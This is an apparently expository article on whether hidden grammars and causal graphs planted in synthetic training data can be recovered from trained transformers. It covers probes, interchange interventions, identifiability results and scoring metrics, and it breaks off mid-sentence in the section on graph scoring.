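# Recovering hidden grammars and causal graphs from transformers trained on synthetic data

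## Planting a known structure and looking for it in a trained model

Usually nobody can write down the rules that produced a neural network's training data, so some researchers write the rules first. They generate a training set from a grammar, a causal graph or an invented body of facts, train a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) on that set alone, and then search the trained network for the structure they planted. Because they already know the structure, they can check whether the search's result is correct.

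Three rules are enough for an example:

- S → a S a
- S → b S b
- S → c

To generate a string, an experimenter starts with S and keeps replacing it with the right-hand side of a rule until no S remains. This produces strings such as c, aca, bcb, abcba and bbacabb, in which the letters mirror each other around a single c. The experimenter then trains a transformer on many of these strings, without showing it S, the rules or which letters pair up. The question is whether the transformer still forms something like the rules internally, and whether an outsider could recover them.

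Part of the motive comes from AI safety. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described an idea from Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah proposed training a model to predict, never letting it act, and examining its internals to learn what it has picked up about the world. He called this microscope AI. Applied to Google Translate, it would give users the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system instead of translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, and Hubinger's later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), argues that the cost of the scheme depends heavily on the quality of the extraction tools. In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai asked whether a toy network would make a fair first test, and Daniel Filan later remarked that, to his knowledge, no new Go knowledge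 had come from looking inside superhuman Go programs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reported that some versions of microscope AI were feasible, though few scientists had the mix of skills to use them. A scientist who extracts a rule from a model of real data has no known answer to check it against, so the extraction method has to be tested on models trained on data whose structure is known.

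### Grammars and causal graphs

The three rules form a context-free grammar (CFG), a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol into a sequence of symbols until only visible tokens remain. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to S whatever its neighbours are. S is a nonterminal, a symbol that labels a span of tokens and never appears in the finished string. A parse tree records which rule rewrote which symbol. In the tree for abcba, one S covers the whole string, another covers bcb, and the innermost covers c alone. Every string of this grammar has exactly one tree, but an English sentence can have more than one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Groucho Marx's "One morning I shot an elephant in my pajamas", which has one tree where the speaker is in the pajamas and another where the elephant is.

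A probabilistic CFG (PCFG) gives each rule a probability. If the rules that add a pair of letters each have probability 0.3 and the rule that produces c has probability 0.4, the grammar generates abcba with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses the example of an employee who may or may not bring an umbrella to work. The weather, the forecast and a late start to the morning each have an arrow to the umbrella, and the weather also has one to the forecast. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, here that a late start does not affect the forecast. A structural causal model (SCM) adds equations and noise to the graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is right nine days in ten and the employee starts late one morning in five. When on time, the employee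 follows the forecast. When late, the employee takes an umbrella on half of rainy days and on no sunny ones. The probability that the employee takes an umbrella on a rainy day is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Suppose we set the forecast to "sun" whatever the weather and leave every other equation unchanged. This is an intervention on the data-generating process, written *do*(Forecast = sun). It lowers the umbrella's probability on rainy days by 0.72, to 0.10. This difference measures how much of the effect of rain passes through the forecast. Jin and Rinard base their account of probing on this kind of difference.

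### What goes on inside the transformer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training slightly adjusts its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. After "ab", a perfect model of the PCFG above would give 0.3 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.4 to c. After "abc", it would give probability 1 to b, then to a, then to the end of the string.

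To predict b after "abc", the network has to carry information from the second position to the third. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how. Each position has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. With $h_\ell$ for that vector after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

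The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so at best it learns how likely each token is to follow another. On the mirror strings, it would assign probabilities of 0.3 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.4 to the end after every c.

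Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A residual-stream vector can therefore contain information that no later layer uses, which causes many of the problems with the tools below.

### Three levels of success

The weakest form of success is matching the output distribution, which means that the model gives each next token the same probability as the grammar or SCM does. This is little evidence of how the model computes those probabilities. Only 31 mirror strings have nine tokens or fewer, and they make up about 92 percent of what the PCFG generates. A network could learn a shortcut, such as a lookup table of those 31 strings. It would then predict perfectly on a training set cut off at nine tokens, but it would have no rule for nesting and would fail on strings of eleven tokens.

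Latent-variable recovery means finding the hidden values behind one particular input. For abcba, that means finding the tree, or at least finding that the last a closes the span that the first a opened. In the umbrella case, it could mean working out from the umbrella alone whether it rained that day.

Rule recovery means finding the general rules, which are the three productions of the grammar or the arrows of the graph, up to harmless changes such as renaming S. The data do not always determine these rules, even in principle. One way to look for a grammar's rules is to collect correct trees for many strings and list the rewrites that occur in them. This is circular when the trees come from a classifier trained on the experimenter's own trees, because the classifier's training labels came from the grammar.

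### Reading activations

The most common tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a hidden variable from them. For the mirror strings, an experimenter could collect the residual-stream vector at every c, label each one with the number of spans still open, and fit a classifier to the pairs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers. High accuracy on new strings shows that the vectors contain the information, but low accuracy doesn't show that they lack it, because it may be in a form too complicated for the probe.

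A stronger probe raises the opposite worry, because a large enough one could recover the tokens from the vector and count the open spans itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends the simplest probe that works. It cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model. Baselines are meant to catch this, and they matter a good deal in scoring.

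No baseline removes the other limitation of probes, which is that they train on the true labels. Someone must already have the trees or the values of the hidden causes, so a probe can only confirm a structure that the experimenter knows. This is a serious gap for microscope AI, where the whole point is to learn something new.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is a copy of the second value. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first value, even though that value has no effect on the output.

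Something similar turns up in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, from Pythia, a public family with checkpoints from throughout training. By step 1,000, the probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size, where 0.5 is chance. Xun then pushed the residual stream along the direction each probe had found. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect on the answer was no larger than the spread of effects from pushes in random directions. A single push at a single site is about the mildest intervention available, so a more elaborate one might have worked. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a high probe score shows that the model uses what the probe found.

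An experimenter can inspect attention weights without labels, for example by checking whether some head attends to the first a of abcba when the model is about to predict the last one. Such a pattern is suggestive, but the weights show only where a head takes information from, while a separate set of matrices determines what information it takes. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

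### Changing activations

Finding out whether a model uses something requires intervening on activations inside the network, rather than on the process that made the data. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) compares an intervention on a high-level causal model with one on a tiny network that computes a true-or-false function. Setting one variable of the causal model to "true" makes its output true. Changing a hidden value of the network from −0.34 to 1.34 moves the network's output from −1.2 to 0.48, which also counts as true.

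Ablation is the bluntest form. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero or with its average and measures how much worse the model gets. A variant called amnesic probing removes only the direction $w$ that a linear probe reads, replacing the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If performance drops, the model depended on something the experimenter removed, though the experimenter may have removed other information along with the target. Unchanged performance does not prove that the model wasn't using the target information, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

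Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on "aac", save the activation at the second position, and substitute it at the same position when running the model on "abc". If the prediction after c changes from b to a, that activation carries the letter's identity and the model uses it to make the prediction. Patching everything outside a chosen set of components also tests whether that set is sufficient on its own. The results are rarely clear-cut, and Barez and colleagues estimate that such a set typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

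An interchange intervention patches an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues suppose that a network adds three numbers by first summing two of them, and that some location L holds this partial sum. The test runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the value at L with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the small network with the idle value, the output would stay at 6, showing that the value is unused, which the probe missed. The share of swaps on which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses as a graded measure. The variable need not be stored in a single neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a version that translates the activations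 into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and translates back.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on sentence pairs labeled by an explicit logical algorithm, so they knew the structure behind the answers. BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary English, reached 88.5 percent after further training on the task, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm's tree. An older recurrent network reached 46 percent and showed no such structure. However, the training set also included labels for the intermediate phrases, which revealed part of the hidden structure during training. Without those labels, BERT fell to 54.5 percent.

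Like probes, interchange interventions depend on a known answer. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in this kind of analysis the researcher supplies the causal model, and the swaps only test it. Interchange interventions give much better evidence than probes about whether the trained network uses a structure, but they are no more likely to reveal one that nobody had thought of.

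### Probing as a question about the data

Jin and Rinard asked what a probe's accuracy is evidence of. They start from the structural causal model (SCM) that generated the training text. Some of its variables appear in the text and others are latent, and they test whether the language model has learned to represent the latent ones.

Jin and Rinard's test case is a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. A program is a string of six to ten actions, such as move, turn_left or put_marker. Each training example gives the grid before the program, the grid after it, and the program itself. The grids in between are the latent variables. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on a million examples, and it then wrote correct programs for 92.4 percent of unseen pairs of grids. They then probed the model's activations for the robot's state after each action: its position, its direction and whether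 it faced a rock.

The hidden rules can raise a probe's score by three paths. They shape the text that the language model learns from, they supply the labels that train the probe, and they supply the labels that score it. Only the path through the language model is of interest. Write M for the true rules, M′ for an alternative set, and acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a probe when the language model learned from rules A and the probe trains and scores on labels from rules B. The ideal measurement is

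$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M),$$

the loss in accuracy had the language model grown up under other rules. That means training a second language model. The cheap measurement, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), needs only a second probe. Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline if acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), and if the corresponding inequality acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) also holds. The first condition makes the cheap difference no larger than the ideal one, so a positive cheap difference guarantees a positive ideal one.

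M′ permutes the meanings of three actions, so that turn_right turns the robot left, turn_left moves it, and move turns it right. The conditions hold because the two sets of rules are equally hard to learn.

They also separated two kinds of latent state. The grid after the sixth to tenth action is "bound", because training examples show such grids as final states. The grid after the third action is "free", because it never appears in the training text, and odd rules could fit that text but produce a different grid at that point. For example, put_marker might send the robot to a random square and the next action might bring it back. With a two-layer nonlinear probe, raw accuracy was about 58 percent on free states and 51 percent on bound ones. Subtracting the baseline reversed the order, leaving about 7 points for free states and 15 for bound ones. Most of the raw accuracy therefore came from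 the probe itself. The remainder was positive for both linear and nonlinear probes, including when they were trained on one kind of state and tested on the other.

This gives a different answer to the debate over probe size. A powerful probe is not a problem here, because it can fit the baseline labels equally well. Barez and colleagues' preference for simple probes makes sense when no valid baseline is available, as with most natural text.

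However, the test can support the hypothesis but cannot refute it, so it is not a demanding one. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was indistinguishable from noise, which they attribute to the two sets of labels being nearly mirror images. They hold that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough and that a negative one refutes nothing. The inequality supports them on both counts. Their main test also establishes only latent-variable recovery. It shows that the robot's position is in the activations because of what the model learned, but leaves open whether the model uses that position, or whether anyone could read the meaning of "move" from the weights.

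The method also requires a definite alternative to the true rules. One is easy to define for a made-up language, but not for parts of speech in English. Jin and Rinard concede that nobody can say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

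## How much of a grammar or causal graph the data can determine

Different rules can produce the same training text, as with the odd version of put_marker in Jin and Rinard's robot language, and training a model on that text cannot determine which rule produced it. A planted structure is identifiable only if every other structure that would have produced the same data differs from it in unimportant ways, such as the names of its symbols.

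A researcher looking for planted structure in a network faces two problems. First, different structures can generate the same distribution of data. A transformer is trained only on strings, so if two grammars give every string the same probability, the data cannot show which one the experimenter wrote. A network that has learned the other grammar has learned everything it could from the data, yet a probe for the experimenter's trees may fail on it. Second, several algorithms can fit the trained weights equally well, even when the researcher can read every weight.

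### Learning a language from examples

E. Mark Gold gave the problem its classic formal version in 1967. The learner knows in advance a class of candidate languages, each a set of strings. It receives strings from one of these languages, in any order, with every string of the language appearing at least once, and guesses the language after each string. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, calls such a sequence of strings a text and contrasts it with an informant, which labels each string as in the language or not.

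Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify certain classes of languages from a text, which contains only positive examples. Johnson (2004) sets out the proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, and the mirror strings can illustrate it. Let $L_n$ contain the mirror strings with at most $n$ pairs of letters around the c, and let $L_\infty$ contain all of them. An adversary shows the learner strings from $L_1$ until it guesses $L_1$, then adds strings from $L_2$ until it guesses $L_2$, and so on. If the learner always follows, it changes its guess forever and never identifies $L_\infty$. If it stops following, perhaps by jumping to $L_\infty$, the adversary shows only strings from the current $L_n$ from then on, and the learner never identifies that language. Every finite set of strings has a context-free grammar, so every $L_n$ is context-free. $L_\infty$ is context-free too,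 so no learner can identify all the context-free languages from a text. An informant removes this obstacle by also giving negative examples, a difference that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out.

Johnson points out that the theorem, which is often misread, concerns the relations among the candidate languages, not the complexity of any single language. A class with only one language is trivially learnable, however intricate that language is. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including those with a built-in preference for simple hypotheses, so a transformer's biases would not exempt the model.

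Gold's theorem matters less for planted-structure experiments because they draw their strings at random, with no adversary choosing the order. In Gold's setting, a learner that guesses too large a language never sees a string that proves it wrong. With random samples, the absence of a string becomes evidence against that guess. About 8 percent of the strings from the mirror PCFG are longer than nine tokens, so the chance of seeing none of them in 100 random strings is about 1 in 3,300. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) proves more generally that a learner given independent random samples can, with probability 1, settle on exactly the right distribution, provided that the distribution meets mild computability conditions. The number of samples it needs is finite but unknown in advance. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, people usually cite an earlier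 result of this kind, by Horning, as proof that probabilistic CFGs are learnable.

Producing correct strings is much easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's adversary but require only that the learner eventually output new strings that all belong to the language. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite context-free languages. The algorithm keeps a shrinking series of candidate languages that fit the strings so far, and it may end up generating from a very sparse part of the true language. For the mirror language, a generator could produce only correct strings by putting ever more a's on both sides of a c, without ever writing a b. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks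 between generation and identification, ordered by how much of the language the learner must cover. A transformer that matches the planted distribution does far better than such a generator, because it produces every string with the right frequency. But Vitányi and Chater note that no method that learns only probabilities can distinguish two models that generate the same distribution.

### The same strings with different trees

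Johnson gives a pair of grammars that differ in this way. Adding a rule that lets X vanish, we can write them as:

- Grammar 1: X → X a a, or X → nothing
- Grammar 2: X → a X a, or X → nothing

Grammars 1 and 2 both produce every string made of an even number of a's. For aaaa, grammar 1 adds letters in pairs on the right and gives the bracketing [[aa]aa]. Grammar 2 adds one letter on each side and gives [a[aa]a]. Linguists say the grammars have the same weak generative capacity (the set of strings they produce) but different strong generative capacity (the structures they assign to those strings).

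Probabilities do not distinguish the two grammars, because if the letter-adding rule has probability $q$ in both, each generates a string of $2n$ a's with probability $q^n(1-q)$. A preference for simplicity does not distinguish them either, because they have the same number of rules with the same number of symbols in each. Since the strings fit both grammars equally well, if a probe found the trees of grammar 2 in a trained transformer, the architecture or the training procedure must have favoured them.

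The data determine more of the mirror grammar, but other grammars fit the data equally well. We could split S → a S a into S → a T and T → S a, or into S → U a and U → a S, and do the same for b. All three versions generate the same strings with the same probabilities. In the tree for abcba, the first split adds a T that covers bcba, while the second adds a U that covers abcb. The strings show that the first letter matches the last, but not which of these spans, if either, exists.

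### Testing whether a grammar is identifiable

*Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (Hsu, Kakade and Liang, 2012) examines how common such ties are. Its PCFG generates a sentence of fixed length by drawing a tree shape uniformly at random from all binary trees over that length, then a hidden state for the root, a pair of child states for each parent, and a word for each state at the bottom. The parameters $\theta$ are the probabilities of the state and word choices. Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the list of quantities that an observer could measure with unlimited data, such as the probability of every possible sentence. The model is identifiable if, for almost every $\theta$, only finitely many other parameter settings give the same $\mu$. The definition has to allow other settings because the $k$ hidden states can be renamed in $k!$ ways without changing $\mu$.

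Counting equations against unknowns is unreliable because some of the equations may be redundant. Hsu and colleagues describe a restricted PCFG that has more constraints than parameters on two-word sentences and is still not identifiable. Their test uses the Jacobian, a table with one row for each observable quantity and one column for each of the $n$ free parameters, in which every entry is the derivative of that quantity with respect to that parameter. It has three steps:

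1. Pick a parameter setting at random.
2. Compute the Jacobian there.
3. Answer "yes" if its rank is $n$, and "no" otherwise.

The Jacobian's rank is the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters changes the observable quantities. Suppose a grammar chooses a noun with probability $p$ and then the word "dog" with probability $q$, and an observer sees only how often "dog" occurs. That frequency is $pq$, so the Jacobian is the single row $(q, p)$. Its rank is 1 but there are two parameters, so raising $p$ and lowering $q$ to compensate leaves the frequency unchanged. Hsu and colleagues prove that it is enough to compute the rank at one random parameter setting. With probability 1, the test gives "yes" exactly when almost every setting has no rival nearby, meaning no other setting that produces the same observable quantities. In that case, any rivals farther away are finite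 in number.

The general PCFG was not identifiable at sentence lengths of three, four and five, even when the observer knew the probability of every sentence. Hsu and colleagues tested vocabularies of two to eight words and believe the result holds at every length. Two restricted classes are identifiable from the frequencies of word pairs if sentences have at least four words, and from certain statistics of word triples if they have at least three. In one class, a parent chooses its left and right children independently, and in the other it also uses the same probabilities for both. Dependency grammars, whose trees link words directly and have no hidden states, were identifiable from word pairs at a length of three.

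The negative result has limited scope. Each test used sentences of a single length, and data of mixed lengths impose more constraints. In an ordinary PCFG, the rule probabilities also affect the shape of the tree, so the strings carry more information about them. The result holds for almost all parameter settings in which every rule has positive probability. It does not cover the grammars that experimenters usually plant, in which most possible rules have probability zero.

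Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, give conditions under which such a grammar is identifiable. They consider grammars whose rules produce either one word or two nonterminals, and they require three things:

- Every nonterminal has an anchor, a word that it alone can produce.
- Every rule has at least one string in which all parses use that rule at the same point.
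- Adding any new rule over the same symbols would enlarge the language.

Any two PCFGs that meet these conditions and generate the same distribution over strings are identical up to the names of their nonterminals. This holds because each anchor stands in for a hidden symbol. If a, b and c are the anchors of A, B and C, the rule A → B C allows "bc" to appear wherever "a" can. Comparing how often "bc" and "a" appear in the same contexts gives the rule's probability. The split mirror grammar fails the first condition because T produces no single word and so has no anchor. An experimenter who chooses a grammar can check these conditions before training a model.

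### Causal graphs and Markov equivalence

Causal graphs have ties of the same kind. Compare a chain, X → Y → Z, with a fork, X ← Y → Z. In the chain, Y passes the influence of X on to Z. In the fork, Y causes both. The two graphs factor the joint distribution differently:

$$p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid y) \quad\text{and}\quad p(y)\,p(x \mid y)\,p(z \mid y).$$

The chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z can produce exactly the same distributions, because $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ both equal $p(x, y)$. Both graphs imply that X and Z are independent once Y is known, and neither implies any other independence. Together with the reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, they form a Markov equivalence class. In the collider X → Y ← Z, which is outside this class, X and Z are independent but generally become dependent once Y is known. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they link the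 same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other.

This rule determines almost all of the graph in the umbrella example. A late start has no link to the weather or the forecast, so the umbrella is a collider between the late start and each of them. If there is enough data, there are no unmeasured common causes, and no effects happen to cancel, the independences fix all three arrows into the umbrella. They don't fix the direction of the arrow between weather and forecast, so the data would fit just as well if the forecast caused the weather.

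Two variables on their own have no collider to help, and a Gaussian example shows how complete the tie can be. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y = X + N, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(N) = 1,$$

with N independent of X. Then Y has variance 2, and the covariance of X and Y is 1. Now reverse the arrow. Let Y have mean 0 and variance 2, and let

$$X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + M, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(M) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

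with M independent of Y. The variance of X is ¼ × 2 + ½ = 1, and the covariance is ½ × 2 = 1. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so the two models generate exactly the same data.

An intervention on the data-generating process distinguishes the two models. Under *do*(X = 3), the first model gives Y a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. In the reversed model, X has no effect on Y, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 2. A training set that included such interventions and marked which variable the experimenter had set would determine the direction of the arrow.

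Time order can also settle the direction, since Y cannot have caused X if X happened first. For time series, graphs of delayed effects are provably identifiable from this ordering under certain assumptions. But time order doesn't exclude a common cause. If X were an exact copy of an earlier hidden variable H, and Y a noisy copy of H, the joint distribution would be the same as if X caused Y, but setting X by hand would not change Y.

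The order of tokens in a training sequence need not match the causal order, because an experimenter can write the effect before the cause. A transformer that reads Y and then predicts X needs the coefficient ½ on Y, even if the data came from Y = X + N. A researcher who found that coefficient in the weights would have the correct rule for predicting X from Y, but it would be wrong as a causal equation.

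Non-Gaussian noise breaks the tie in a less obvious way. If Y = X + N as before, but X and N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variances stay the same and Y is −2, 0 or 2. X must be +1 when Y is 2, but is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when Y is 0. The uncertainty about X therefore depends on Y, so no equation of the form "X equals a function of Y plus independent noise" can reproduce the data. The forward equation does add independent noise to a function of X, so the data favour it if we assume that the true mechanism adds independent noise. Without that assumption, the reversed arrow is still possible, with a more complicated mechanism.

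### Inputs that never occur in training

Even if a model matches the data distribution exactly, its behavior on other inputs may be undetermined. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the language $a^n b^n$, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules together define this language: the numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may follow a b.

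Now give a trained model the prompt abaa, which already breaks the second rule. It could still obey the first by adding bb, or it could do anything else. The training loss is insensitive to the choice. Its excess over the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

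and a string with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to the sum. No string of the language begins with abaa, so the model's predictions after that prompt appear in none of the remaining terms. Two models can both reach the minimum loss and complete abaa differently. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed this by adding helpful or misleading examples to the training of some transformers. All of them reached the same test loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal on impossible prompts. Transformers with no such extra training still did so part of the time, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

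In realistic data, arguably, almost no string is strictly impossible, and if every string has some positive probability, the minimum of the loss determines the model's distribution. But Reizinger and colleagues argue that real training only gets close to the minimum, and that two models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently on rare inputs. For example, only about one in 46,000 strings from the mirror PCFG is longer than 41 tokens, so a model that stops counting correctly beyond that length can still have a loss extremely close to the best possible, even though the data determine the rule.

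### From the weights to an algorithm

Even if the data single out one structure and the model behaves perfectly, a researcher still has to work out what the network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence allow only one answer. They used multi-layer perceptrons, without attention, that were small enough to list the candidate explanations. The main task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A mechanistic explanation has to identify the intermediate steps the network uses and the neurons that carry them out.

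Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions and found 159 with a perfect score, including matches for both algorithms.

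Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209.

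Some of these explanations disagree only about situations that never arise. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, two interpretations assign the same gate to every neuron except the output. If P and Q are the two neurons that feed the output, one interpretation makes it "not P" and the other makes it "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs to XOR produces. The $a^n b^n$ model is similarly ambiguous after an impossible prompt. Here, though, a researcher can create the missing case by swapping in P's activation from another run. A stricter test would therefore rule out some of the explanations, but not all, since the 159 perfect matches had already passed tests with swaps.

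Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a rival for using one more neuron. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. Training may also reduce the number of possible explanations. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, though the decline stopped at about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for planted grammars, which require much more of a network than XOR with its four possible inputs. But transformers are much larger than these networks, and they can perform equally well on strings of balanced brackets with very different attention patterns.

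Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. This standard may be enough for an engineer, but it can't establish whether a network recovered a particular planted rule, because two explanations can be equally useful even if only one contains that rule.

Studies of larger language models have so far given mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that holds widely, many of the rival circuits are samples of one mechanism, and the problem is milder than the number of circuits suggests. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of an analyst's choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique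 and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. It found that alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence was high.

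## Scoring a partial recovery

Experiments with planted structure usually end in partial success. A model may predict well but fail on deep nesting, or a method may recover most of a graph but reverse one arrow. Researchers score these outcomes numerically, but each score omits some information about the result.

### Distributions

The KL divergence can compare whole strings, but researchers often average it over tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, sampled a set $S$ of strings from a grammar and compared the true next-token probabilities $p^*$ with the model's probabilities $p$ at every position:

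$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{1}{\text{len}(x)+1}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big).$$

One model had a divergence of only 0.0046 per token on the hardest grammar, but the strings run to about 300 tokens, so the divergence for a whole string is about 1.4.

The other common score is the share of generated strings that the grammar allows. It helps because KL divergence barely penalizes a small amount of ungrammatical output. A model that matches the mirror PCFG except for putting 5 percent of its probability on ungrammatical strings has a KL divergence of only −log 0.95, or about 0.05. But this score doesn't penalize a model for leaving out valid strings. A model that only writes "c" scores 100 percent on the mirror language, even though its KL divergence is infinite because it gives "aca" no probability. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also estimated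 how many different strings their models could produce.

Both scores depend mostly on common strings. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) reports an experiment in which a small transformer was trained on nested parentheses until its loss was very low. The model's error stayed low on longer inputs of the same depth but grew with deeper nesting, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in every test. The paper also gives a proof that the KL divergence splits into a sum with one term for each subgrammar, roughly the rules reachable from one nonterminal. Reporting those terms separately would show which part of a grammar the model got wrong, and testing by depth would catch failures that are too rare to affect the loss.

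### Trees

The usual score for a tree compares its brackets, the spans of tokens that its nonterminals cover. Precision $P$ is the share of recovered brackets that are in the true tree, recall $R$ is the share of true brackets that the method recovered, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Unlabelled F1 compares only the spans. Labelled F1 also requires the right nonterminal on each span, so if a method invents its own symbols, someone first has to match them to the grammar's nonterminals.

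The split versions of the mirror grammar show that a low score does not always mean a failure to learn. For abcba, the version with T has brackets around abcba, bcba, bcb, cb and c. The version with U has them around abcba, abcb, bcb, bc and c. Three of the five brackets match, so the unlabelled F1 is 0.6, although the two grammars generate the same strings with the same probabilities. One of the three matches is guaranteed, since every tree has a bracket around the whole string.

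Allen-Zhu and Li used grammars with a fixed number of levels, so each token has exactly one ancestor at each level. They measured how often a probe predicted that ancestor correctly. For one grammar, probes on the trained model were right 100 percent of the time just below the root and 98.3 percent three levels further down. On an untrained model of the same design, they were right 92.8 and 47.2 percent of the time. Training therefore added about 7 points near the root and 51 points lower down, a difference that can't be seen from the trained model's scores alone.

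### Graphs

Suppose the true graph has the arrows A → B, A → D, B → C and D → C, and a method recovers A → B, C → B, A → D and A → C. Two of its four arrows are correct, and it found two of the four true ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If direction doesn't matter, the link between B and C counts too, and all three scores rise to 0.75.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose link is wrong. Here B → C is reversed, D → C is missing and A → C is extra, so the distance is 3. Some researchers count a reversal as one deletion and one insertion, which raises it to 4. A method that reported no arrows would also get 4.

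Neither F1 nor SHD measures how useful the graph is for predicting interventions on the data-generating process. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a score that does. If the graph makes Y a parent of X, it predicts that setting X leaves Y unchanged. Otherwise, it predicts the effect by averaging over the parents of X:

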